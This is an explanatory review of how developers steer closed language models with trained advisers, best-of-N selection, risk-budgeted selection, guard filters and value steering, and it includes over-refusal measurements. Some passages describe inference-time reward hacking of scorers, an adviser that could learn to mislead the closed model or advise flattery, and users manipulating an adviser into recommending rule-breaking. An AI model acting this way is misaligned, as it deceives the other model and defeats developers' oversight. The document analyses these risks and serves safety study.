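In RuleArena's tax problems, the model receives a person's financial details and the full filing instructions, and must calculate the exact tax owed or refunded. The reward is 1 for the correct amount and 0 for anything else. The team used the three-step version with Qwen3 8B as the adviser and GPT-4.1 Mini as the closed model, with 75 problems for training and 25 for testing.

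| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini alone | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with an untrained adviser | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with a GEPA prompt | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the trained adviser | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with the adviser trained on GPT-4.1 Mini | 85.6% |

The trained adviser's 12-point gain on GPT-4.1 Mini amounts to only three of the 25 test problems. All the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests five runs through the test, or 125 answers. The standard error of a score p from n independent answers is √(p(1 − p) / n). If the 125 answers were independent, the gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. But a model that misreads a tax rule will probably get the same problem wrong in every run. If the four repeat runs added no information, the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin lies between these two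 figures, and testing both systems on the same problems probably narrows it.

So the gain on GPT-4.1 Mini could be mostly luck. The 18-point gain on GPT-5.2 and the 25-point gap between the trained and untrained advisers are better evidence, though neither estimate is precise. GEPA's loss of 6 points is too small to show that its prompt did any harm. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1 Mini alone scored 56% on a test of the same size, nearly 9 points lower than the later figure, which is another reason to distrust small differences here.

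### Software and translation

The software task was to fix bugs in Tenacity, a Python library for retrying failed operations. An agent earned 0 for failing to fix a bug and between 0.5 and 1 for fixing it, with more for using fewer of the 40 steps allowed, so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75. Before training, the adviser wrote long repair plans with sample code. In one example after training, it told the agent only to search the code for a particular word.

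The average number of steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3 (about 17%) for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 19.1 to 14.4 (about 25%) for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, advised by the model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from 8.1 steps to 7.1 and fixed about as many bugs as before. All the bugs came from one library, Tenacity, so the adviser may have learned more about that library than about how to guide a programmer.

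For translation, the team used Kalamang, a language with so few written sources that models have to work from one book about it. They scored the output with chrF, which compares its character sequences with those of a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A trained Llama 3.1 8B adviser raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 33.2 to 42.5, while the same adviser before training made almost no difference. A transferred adviser produced only a small gain on GPT-5, probably because a stronger model already gets more out of the book's examples and leaves the adviser less to add.

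### Advice or finished answers

When Asawa and colleagues read the advice in the first version of their experiments, they found that the adviser often solved the tax or mathematics problem itself, and the closed model copied the solution with light changes. In translation, the adviser offered several complete translations to choose from. The researchers call this over-advising. The reward encourages it because a correct answer in the advice earns the same score as a useful hint. A developer in this position is largely using a retrained open model and paying for an expensive closed model to edit its answers.

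In *ExecTune*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in a test on school mathematics. They used the Advisor Models recipe to train Qwen3 1.7B to guide Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Haiku's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 84.6%. But Qwen scored 73.4% by itself, slightly better than Haiku without advice.

Their own recipe first trains the guide to imitate strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping only those that Haiku could carry out. It then trains the guide with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to check for leaked answers and a penalty when Haiku does worse with the guide than without it. This raised accuracy to 93.6%, although some of the gain came from Sonnet. The programming result is better evidence that advice can help without containing the answer. On the programming problems, the guide alone solved 47.5% and Claude 3 Haiku alone solved 68.7%, but together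 they solved 84.0%.

### Training with a cheap model

Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an adviser directly with an expensive closed model would take about 32,000 calls to that model. Each piece of advice requires one call. For example, 10 passes through 400 training examples, with 8 pieces of advice per example on each pass, require 32,000 calls.

In the first version of the paper, the team put the cost of 64,000 calls to GPT-4o Mini at around $10, so 32,000 calls would cost about $5. The same 32,000 calls to a model 100 times as expensive would cost about $500. Costs would be far higher for an agent because it may call the model 20 times in a single attempt. The developer also needs hardware to train the adviser, and the team used a machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

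The developer can avoid most of the API cost by training the adviser with a cheap model and then attaching it to an expensive one. GPT-5.2's tax adviser was trained this way. The transfer can work because the advice is in ordinary language, which any capable model can read. It can also work across providers, with some loss. The adviser that learned users' preferred review lengths with GPT-4o Mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.43 to 0.84. With GPT-4o Mini itself, the method reached 0.96 in the first version of the experiment.

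### A larger test on newer models

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer closed models on 320 test tasks from BFCL, a benchmark in which a model must call software functions correctly over several turns of conversation. All the small advisers were Qwen3 8B.

| System | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 57.8% | 54.9% |
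| With an untrained small adviser | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| With a GEPA prompt | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| With a second copy of itself as adviser | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| With a small adviser trained on outcomes | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| With a small adviser trained by AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The adviser trained on outcomes, as in Advisor Models, raised the closed model's score by about 4 points. That gain seems a better guide to what a developer should expect than the tax result. The adviser beat GEPA by 2 points on Gemini and 1 point on Claude. Claude did better with advice from a second copy of itself, which needs no training but means paying for Claude twice.

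AdviSD adds more specific lessons to the reward. After an imperfect attempt, another model reads the record and suggests which pieces of advice should have been different. Many of these corrections concern steps that the closed model would have taken anyway, so the software tries to keep only those where the advice mattered. Ideally it would compare the closed model's token probabilities with and without the advice, but those are not available. It uses the adviser's own probabilities instead. For a recorded response y with T tokens, it computes:

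c = (1/T) Σ_t [ log π(y_t | with advice, y_<t) − log π(y_t | without advice, y_<t) ]

The software discards a correction if c is close to zero, which means the advice made little difference to how predictable the response was. The adviser is a crude stand-in for Gemini or Claude, but the choice of corrections seems to matter. Keeping the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9% on Gemini, 5 points less than AdviSD.

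Transfer was again only partial. AdviSD advisers trained with one provider's model helped the other's, but less than advisers trained for that model.

### Compared with retraining, and on unrelated tasks

Asawa and colleagues also compared advice with retraining, using an open model in place of the closed one. They trained a Qwen2.5 3B adviser for Qwen2.5 7B on the Kalamang task, and also trained the 7B model itself with reinforcement learning. Training the 7B model directly raised its score more, but the adviser achieved more than half of that gain. Direct training also raised the score faster at first. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so the final gap is unknown. The comparison covers one task and one pair of small models, and the adviser had less than half as many weights as the 7B model.

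An adviser has the advantage of leaving the closed model's abilities intact, whereas retraining for one task can damage others. To test whether a badly matched adviser would interfere, the team attached the one trained on review lengths to GPT-5 Mini for mathematics, translation and a programming test, and found no loss of performance. A model can probably easily ignore a remark about review length while solving an equation. Plausible but wrong advice about the task itself is harder to ignore. For example, the untrained tax adviser lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 13 points.

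### Preferences and values

The strongest results came from hidden preferences. Besides review length, the team tested reading level and the style of worked mathematics solutions. In the mathematics test, each student liked or disliked being asked questions and being shown several methods. Scores in the first version are shares of the maximum reward.

| Hidden preference | GEPA | Trained adviser |
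|---|---|---|
| Review length | about 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Reading level | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Style of mathematics solutions | 0.42 | 0.95 |

GEPA did no better than an unoptimised prompt. But the main length test had only five users, and anyone who knew their preferences could have listed them in a five-line prompt. With 100 users, a prompt listing everyone's preferred length scored 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the model without advice and 0.85 for the model with the trained adviser. Even then, a developer who had the list could look up each user and insert only that user's line into the prompt.

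The adviser is more useful when nobody has the list of preferences but something can score the answers. In these experiments, the scoring function contained the preferences. A real company would have to rely on users' ratings or edits, which are noisier and much scarcer. The team also told the adviser to think about length. Without that hint, the adviser reached only 0.75 in the same training time and needed about six times as long to catch up.

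The values a company cares about, such as honesty, have to guide answers to questions nobody foresaw, sometimes against the wishes of the person asking. A preferred length is not a value in this sense, because it belongs to one person and nothing else has to be weighed against it. An adviser could be trained on a value like honesty, but the reward would have to come from a judge model or from people. If it came from customer ratings, the adviser might learn that flattery scores well and advise the closed model to flatter.

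An open model can also supply values without learning them from rewards. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pool of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness and honour, and selects the six most relevant to a question. It uses activation steering to make Llama 3 8B write one comment from the viewpoint of each selected value, and ChatGPT composes an answer from the comments. On health dilemmas, the answers covered 34.9% of the relevant values, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT alone and 18.1% when fine-tuned models wrote the comments. A developer can therefore partly steer a closed model's answers by using activation steering on an open one. But the score is higher when an answer mentions more of the relevant viewpoints, while a company usually wants its assistant to act on a few.

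### When advice conflicts with the closed model's training

None of the tasks in Advisor Models requires the closed model to do anything its provider would object to. The advice is only text in the prompt, so it has no more authority than the developer's other instructions, and the closed model can disregard it.

Closed models often don't change their plans after receiving advice. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to predict the outcome of each action that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed. Claude changed its action at only about a fifth of the steps where it received a prediction. Of the predictions that led to a change, 77% warned of a failure or a dead end, compared with 29% of the others. The team then trained the adviser to give predictions only when it expected a problem, and Claude's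 success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks.

In these tasks Claude and its adviser were working toward the same outcome, and a warning helped Claude reach it. A model has no such reason to follow advice that conflicts with its provider's training. If the travel company's adviser recommends hiding a cheaper rival hotel, Claude may mention the hotel anyway. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that prompting is futile for some dimensions of a model's values, and advice given through the prompt would presumably meet the same resistance.

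Some developers want the closed model to make the final decision. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a small model to check requests for harm. Ordinary safety filters block whatever they flag, even when the provider's rules would allow an answer. In the paper's test, one such filter, Llama Guard 3, handled only 57% of harmless requests correctly. The small adviser instead adds a short warning to the request, and the closed model decides how to answer under its provider's rules. The adviser judged 95% of harmless requests and 86% of harmful ones correctly. When it misses a harmful request, the only remaining protection is the closed model's training.

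Reinforcement learning might also teach the adviser to get around the closed model's training. The reward favours any wording that gets the desired answer, so if the closed model resists, the adviser could learn to mislead it about the situation. A developer can check for this by reading the advice, but would have to keep checking because the adviser writes new advice for every request.

Users can exploit the adviser too, because it reads their messages and a small open model is probably easier to manipulate than the closed model it advises. If a user gets the adviser to recommend breaking a company rule, the closed model receives that recommendation as guidance from the developer. The developer can reduce the risk by telling the closed model that its standing instructions take priority over the advice.

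## Choosing among a closed model's answers

An adviser acts before the closed model answers, but a developer can also check the answer before the user sees it. Asking for several answers and keeping the best requires only text access, and it can help a good deal if the model already behaves acceptably some of the time. The hard part is judging automatically which answers are acceptable. A lenient check lets harmful answers through, while a strict one also blocks useful answers, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

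### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the developer's software draws N answers to the same request, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose a fifth of the model's answers to a request are acceptable and the scorer always recognises them. The chance that eight draws contain at least one acceptable answer is:

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83

The developer pays for eight answers, plus the scoring, and delivers one.

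The 83% chance of getting an acceptable answer in eight draws applies to a single request where each draw has a 20% chance of being acceptable. It can be too high when the 20% is an average over many requests. Suppose the model gives acceptable answers 40% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 20%, but eight draws produce an acceptable answer on only 49% of requests.

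Selection leaves the weights alone but changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. A standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that users receive. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper bound for best-of-N:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N u^(N−1), and the average of log(N u^(N−1)) under that density is the right-hand side. The true divergence is smaller if the model often repeats itself, because choosing between identical answers changes nothing.

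The bound grows slowly, from about 1.2 for 8 draws to about 4.5 for 256. Best-of-N can also make any single answer at most N times as probable as before, a limit that fine-tuning does not have.

### Why drawing more answers can backfire

Real scorers make mistakes, and a larger N gives them more chances to do so. Suppose again that a fifth of answers are acceptable, but that another 1% are bad answers that the scorer rates above every acceptable one. Best-of-N now succeeds only if the draws include an acceptable answer and none of the misjudged ones, which has probability:

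0.99^N − 0.79^N

This is 20% for one draw and 77% for eight. It peaks at 83% for 14 draws, then falls to 37% at 100 draws.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that as N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. A developer can set N at the peak, but finding it requires a sample of answers with trustworthy ratings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on school mathematics problems and countered the fall by lowering the scores of answers that looked atypical.

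Many developers filter out unsafe answers and then pick the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this on 714 harmful requests, with 256 answers to each from the open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and another classifier judged whether the final choice was harmful. With one answer per request, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were harmful, compared with 13.4% of the final choices when there were 256 to choose from. Ranking the same answers with a different reward model lowered the 13.4% to 6.8%.

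The filter made the same mistakes both times, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. A developer therefore has to test the filter and the quality scorer together, at the N they intend to use.

### Safety Game's risk budget

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, replace the filter with a limit on average risk. The candidates include a fallback, usually a refusal, which they treat as safe but useless. Every candidate i has a helpfulness score h_i and a risk score s_i, and the method measures both relative to the fallback:

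M_i = h_i − h_fallback and Δ_i = s_i − s_fallback

A standard solver for linear programs then chooses the probability π_i of returning each candidate:

maximise Σ_i π_i M_i, subject to Σ_i π_i Δ_i ≤ T

T is the risk budget. If no choice of probabilities meets the limit, the software returns the fallback. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule from a game in which the model must commit to an answer without knowing whether the user means harm.

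Suppose answer A has helpfulness M = 1 and risk Δ = 0.5, answer B has M = 3 and Δ = 2, and the risk budget is 1. A filter that removes every answer with Δ above 1 always returns A. Safety Game returns A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, which raises average helpfulness from 1 to 1.67 and brings average risk to exactly 1. But a third of users get an answer with twice the permitted risk, so the method is a poor fit for strict compliance, where every answer has to be acceptable. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh mention the option of always returning the most likely candidate, which here is A.

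### What Safety Game assumes about the scores

By default, the software asks the model itself whether each candidate answers the question well and whether it is "potentially harmful or policy-violating". The score is the logarithm of the probability of YES, given that the reply is YES or NO:

s_i = log( p_YES / (p_YES + p_NO) )

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call Safety Game black-box, but its default version is grey-box because its scores need the closed model's token probabilities. That version would not run on GPT-6 Astra, for example. Some APIs still return partial probabilities, which might be enough. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a different safety detector lost only 0.25 points of accuracy when limited to the five most likely tokens. A developer can also have a separate open-weight model score the answers, so that Safety Game needs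 only text from the closed model.

Averaging logarithms can hide a large risk. Suppose the fallback has a 1% chance of being harmful, one answer has a 0.01% chance and another has a 90% chance. If the software returns each of the two answers half the time, the chance of harm is about 45%, but the average log risk is slightly below the fallback's, so the mixture satisfies even a budget of zero.

If every risk score is within ε of the true risk, the method guarantees that enforcing a tighter budget of T − 2ε keeps the true average risk within T. The factor of 2 allows for errors in both the candidate's score and the fallback's. The proof is sound, but it requires a limit on the scorer's worst error, and the answers that exploit a scorer are the ones on which it makes rare, large errors.

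### Safety Game's results

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared their method with six other rules for choosing from the same candidates, using five open-weight models and four benchmarks. HHH has 221 multiple-choice questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and SafetyBench has 11,435 about safety. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common falsehoods. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

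Safety Game came first in 14 of the 20 combinations, including two ties. The table compares it with the best competing method on the two safety benchmarks.

| Model | SafetyBench accuracy, best rival | SafetyBench accuracy, Safety Game | SORRY-Bench unsafe answers, best rival | SORRY-Bench unsafe answers, Safety Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7% | 54.8% | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 54.4% | 29.5% | 14.2% |
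| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 56.1% | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.6% | 39.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 57.4% | 60.1% | 0.9% | 22.3% |

The gains on the first three models are large. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the failure on Llama 3.2 1B to poor risk scores from such a small model. On GPT-OSS 20B, they argue that the safest competing methods mostly chose blunt refusals, while Safety Game chose more informative ones. A judge model rated the refusals from 1 to 3, but several published averages are below 1, the lowest possible rating, so they are hard to trust.

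Only TruthfulQA used answers that the tested model had written. The other three benchmarks supplied the candidate answers, so they test how well the method chooses but provide little evidence about whether a model's own answers would include a good one.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also argue that the gain comes from the linear program and not from the scores. On SORRY-Bench, they gave the same Llama Guard scores to Safety Game and to a simple filter that keeps the most helpful answer below a risk cutoff. Their text reports safe choices on 419 of the 440 requests for Safety Game and 338 for the best filter, but their table gives 392 for that filter, which reduces the lead from 81 to 27. The filter also had a lower expected rate of unsafe answers, 10.9% against 15.5% for Safety Game. The claim that no filter can match the linear program seems unproven, because they tried no cutoff below 0.1 even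 though the number of safe choices was still rising as the cutoff tightened. Simply taking the answer that Llama Guard scored as safest gave 436 safe choices.

The same experiment shows how sensitive the method is to its budget.

| Risk budget T | Expected rate of unsafe answers | Safe choices out of 440 | Refusal quality (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.1% | 436 | 2.01 |
| −2 | 15.5% | 419 | 2.11 |
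| −1 | 27.2% | 365 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 39.7% | 262 | 1.95 |

The theory assumes a budget of zero or more. A budget of zero should make the average answer no riskier than a refusal, but in practice it put 40% of the probability on unsafe answers. Llama Guard disagreed with the human labels on a quarter of the answers, and averaging logarithms may have made the problem worse. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prefer a budget of −2, but this makes unsafe answers 14 times as likely as a budget of −5 does and improves refusal quality by a tenth of a point, so most companies would probably choose −5.

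### Trained scorers and fixed checks

BBox-Adapter, the 2024 method from Sun and colleagues that builds an answer sentence by sentence, trains its own scorer. The scorer has only 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights. Training raises its score g for correct or preferred answers and lowers it for the closed model's other answers. The aim is to approximate this distribution:

p(y | x) = p_closed(y | x) · exp(g(x, y)) / Z(x)

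Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Sun and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's Azure service. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. Running costs are per thousand questions.

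| System | StrategyQA accuracy | Training cost | Running cost | GSM8K accuracy | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | none | $0.41 | 67.5% | none | $1.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 76.9% | $153.00 | $7.50 | 69.9% | $216.50 | $28.30 |
| Scorer picks a complete answer | 69.9% | $2.77 | $2.20 | 71.1% | $7.54 | $3.10 |
| Scorer guides each sentence | 71.6% | $3.48 | $5.37 | 74.3% | $11.58 | $12.46 |

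On average, guiding each sentence was 31 times cheaper to train than the fine-tuned model and 1.8 times cheaper to run. It still cost 10 to 13 times as much per question as the unmodified model. The prices are for a model from 2023, so the ratios may not hold today.

On TruthfulQA, the task closest to a value like honesty, fine-tuning raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 77% to 95%, while the best scorer raised it to only 83.6%. Sun and colleagues also compared the scorer with LoRA on the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. On StrategyQA, Mixtral's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.1% with the scorer and to at least 73.8% with LoRA, though LoRA needed twice as much training memory as the scorer.

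Sometimes an ordinary program can check the answers. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) combines hard checks, which remove any answer that fails, with softer scores for qualities such as plausibility. Nearly all the benefit came from the hard checks and from having several candidates to choose among. Together they raised the safety of generated code by up to 28 points, although the gain was close to zero where the first answer was already good. Having a language model choose and weight the softer scores for each task added no measurable benefit, because the answers that passed the hard checks had similar scores. A travel company could use a hard check to compare the hotels in each answer with its list of partners, but no program can check honesty so directly.

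### Over-refusal

All of SORRY-Bench's requests are unsafe, so a strict budget sacrifices little helpfulness there. To measure the loss elsewhere, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tried Safety Game on 100 everyday requests, half of them on sensitive topics such as medicine and law. It returned the refusal on three of them, while a filter and plain best-of-N never did. Refusals were more common on TruthfulQA, where a version of Safety Game with a linear penalty for exceeding the budget refused 38% of the questions with Llama 3.2 1B and 17% with Llama 3.1 8B.

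In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured both kinds of error with Jev, a model that returns the probability that a text is harmful. The answers came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model. The harmless requests contained alarming words, as in "What is suicide?"

| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
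| Jev blocks requests scoring 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Jev blocks requests at 0.9 or more and reviews answers to those between 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The third set-up refused fewer harmless requests mainly because it blocked fewer requests outright. The review of answers was not very accurate. Six of the 13 answers Jev blocked at that stage were safe, including one about staging a massacre for a television show. Jev reviewed each answer without seeing the request, so it may have missed the context that made the answer harmless.

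Test sets full of alarming words overstate how often a filter would block answers to ordinary users. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guard models blocked between 2.3% and 2.8% of answers in real harmless traffic, about the same as other guard models. Even at that rate, a guard can block far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard blocks 95% of harmful answers and 2.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 2,500 harmless ones, or about 26 harmless answers for every harmful one.

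*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found that rule-based checks refused harmless requests most often, while reviewing the output with a model such as Llama Guard gave a better balance.

Retraining can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. In the trial by Pan and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified model refused 5% of harmless TruthfulQA questions. RA-LLM, which they class as a post-generation method, raised this to 36%, and a fine-tuned defence called SafeDecoding raised it to 54%. Both defences stopped more than 94% of adversarial attacks, compared with 38% for the unmodified model. If users complain about refusals, a developer who uses a filter can at least loosen it the same day.

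### When no answer complies

Selection cannot return an answer that the model never gives. If one answer in 1,000 complies, eight draws will include a compliant one only 0.8% of the time, and it takes about 700 draws to have an even chance of getting one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well selection works depends on how likely the original model is to give good answers.

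BBox-Adapter's transfer tests fit this. Sun and colleagues took scorers trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo and attached them to an older OpenAI model, davinci-002. Accuracy rose by 15 points on StrategyQA, but only from 23.7% to 23.9% on GSM8K. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so a few sampled answers will usually include the right one, whereas a weak model may never reach the right number on a GSM8K mathematics problem.

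The same limit applies when a company's values conflict with the provider's. If a closed model always names the cheaper rival hotel when a user asks for the cheapest room, the travel company's hard check will reject every answer. The software can then send a refusal or change the prompt and try again.

Another model can also rewrite the closed model's answer. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a critic model gives feedback on the answer and a second model corrects it. The corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) reads the request and the answer, and writes a new version only if it finds the answer harmful. Otherwise, it returns an empty text, and the original answer can go to the user unchanged.

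Unlike selection, a corrector can produce an answer that the closed model would never give. But the corrector is often a smaller, weaker model and can introduce its own errors, so the developer should check the rewritten answer in the same way as the original.

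## Following several workplace values at once: prompt, fine-tuning and activation steering compared

Most of the experiments so far scored answers on one goal at a time, but an employee's question can involve several of the many values in a company's code of conduct. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting a model to follow several values in the same answer: naming the values in a system prompt, fine-tuning with LoRA, and activation steering. Combining the prompt with steering scored highest on all three models tested, and fine-tuning made little difference. But the fine-tuning was fairly weak, and two of the three gains from adding steering to the prompt could be due to chance.

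### The PROTECT scenarios

The test questions come from a dataset that Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) built in *PROTECT* to check whether models follow an organisation's values. GPT-4 proposed values, drawing on psychologists' lists of human values and on the policy settings of Microsoft Purview, a data-governance product. Software grouped similar proposals, which left 21 values, including Integrity, Privacy, Innovation, Leadership and Calmness. GPT-4 also wrote the scenarios, each with one response that follows the relevant values and one that violates them. Three language models then voted on which values each scenario involves, and the winning values became its tags.

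In one scenario, a manager wants an intern to go ahead with an algorithm that uses sensitive customer data, without consulting the privacy team. The scenario is tagged Privacy, Compliance, Integrity and Innovation. Some of the values overlap. Privacy and Confidentiality mean nearly the same thing, and PROTECT's definition of Leadership includes getting people to follow security protocols.

Mittal and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 800 of the 3,200 test scenarios: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8 billion weights). A judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, labelled each answer "complies", "violates" or "unclear" for every tagged value. Only "complies" counts as a success, so an answer that protects the customer data but does nothing for Innovation fails on Innovation.

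### Why 87% can mean 61%

With a neutral system prompt, the models complied with about 87% of the tagged values, but they followed every tagged value in only 61% to 64% of the scenarios. The 800 scenarios have 3,448 tags, an average of 4.3 each, so if failures were independent, the models would follow every value in about 55% of scenarios (0.87^4.3 ≈ 0.55). They did somewhat better than that, partly because their failures were concentrated in a few values. They followed Innovation only 33% to 39% of the time, but Compliance, Integrity and Respect more than 92% of the time, so they usually passed scenarios without a difficult value.

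Qwen had roughly 460 failed labels across 314 scenarios, about 1.5 per failing answer. A typical failure is therefore a mostly sensible answer that misses one value.

### Strict compliance with each method

The values prompt names the scenario's tagged values and tells the model to uphold all of them. The table gives strict compliance.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
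| Neutral prompt (baseline) | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Values prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Activation steering alone | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Activation steering and values prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The values prompt helped Qwen and Mistral by 7 to 8 points but made Phi slightly worse. One of Phi's answers, to a scenario with six tags, suggests how this can happen. Phi began by listing five of the tags, left out Flexibility, and then worked through its list. Without the values prompt, its answer had complied with Flexibility.

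The prompt named exactly the values that the judge would score, an advantage that a real company would lack because it would have to list all 21 values or first work out which ones apply. But the prompt gave the model only the names of the values, while the judge also had their definitions. A model can hardly guess from its name that Leadership involves security protocols. A prompt with definitions, or one improved by a search like GEPA, might have done better, but Mittal and colleagues did not test either.

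Identifying which values apply to a request seems to make prompting more effective. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had a language model pick out the values relevant to each request for advice, then prompted with the two most important to the user. This matched the user's priorities better than prompting with their full profile of 19 values. The method needs only text, so developers can use it with closed models.

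### Why fine-tuning gained so little

Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own successful answers. Each model answered 3,000 training scenarios, and the team kept the 1,754 to 2,110 answers per model that the judge passed on every tagged value. Training on these can make a model's good answers more frequent, but it provides few examples of anything the model seldom does. A model that follows Innovation a third of the time, for example, will produce few successful answers to scenarios with that tag. PROTECT includes a compliant and a violating response for every scenario. These pairs would have suited preference training, but the team did not use them for fine-tuning.

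The researchers saved 27 versions of each model, with different learning rates and amounts of training, and chose the one that did best on 200 other scenarios. The best version of Mistral was trained on only about 220 examples and the best version of Phi on about 450, so training had barely changed these two models.

Compared with the original models re-run under the same settings, fine-tuning changed strict compliance by +2.0 points for Qwen, −1.9 for Mistral and +3.0 for Phi. Only Phi's gain was statistically significant. On Qwen, fine-tuning fixed 36% of the failed labels but also broke some that had been correct. Otherwise, strict compliance would have risen by much more than 2 points.

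The team tested the fine-tuned models with the neutral prompt and never with the values prompt, so the models had to infer which values applied. This puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage in the comparison with the values prompt. The team also used only one training recipe and one random seed.

The missing combination, fine-tuning with a prompt, may well be the strongest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a separate LoRA for each value with DPO and used it together with their targeted prompt. This did better overall than the same prompt with activation steering. They used personal values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and a different training method, so the result may not carry over to PROTECT. But it is a good reason not to read the table as evidence that fine-tuning is useless for values.

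### How the steering vectors are built

The steering vector for a value is the model's average activations over answers that comply with the value minus its average activations over answers that violate it. Mittal and colleagues first had the model write two answers for each training scenario, one upholding all the tagged values and one violating all of them. The intern scenario therefore contributed the same pair of answers to the vectors for Privacy, Compliance, Integrity and Innovation. As a result, the 21 vectors were almost identical. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

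Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 1, which points from violation towards compliance, and a part of its own of length 0.25, at right angles to everything else. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then:

1 / (1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.94

Mixing such vectors in different proportions hardly changes the direction of the combined vector, so a developer cannot use the proportions to emphasise one value over another.

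VIAS, short for Value-Isolating Activation Steering, uses different pairs of answers. The model answers a scenario once with a prompt that lists all the tagged values and once with a prompt that leaves out one target value. The software keeps the pair only if the judge finds that the first answer follows the target value and the second does not. Both answers must also comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral. The average overlap between vectors, ignoring sign, fell to about 0.09 for Qwen and 0.10 for Mistral, but only to 0.45 for Phi.

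Vectors with less overlap did not give separate control over each value. When the team steered towards one value at a time, compliance with that value fell on average for Qwen and Mistral. For Phi it rose, but compliance with the other values changed more than twice as much.

The best results in the table come from using a single vector for each model, added in every scenario regardless of its tags. This vector is usually the average over all the pairs that passed. In tests without the values prompt, using only the vectors for a scenario's own tags scored lower on all three models, although that version also weighted the vectors differently. Steering here seems to make the models generally more likely to act on whatever values are relevant, which may be why it helps more when the prompt names those values.

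### Overlap in other studies

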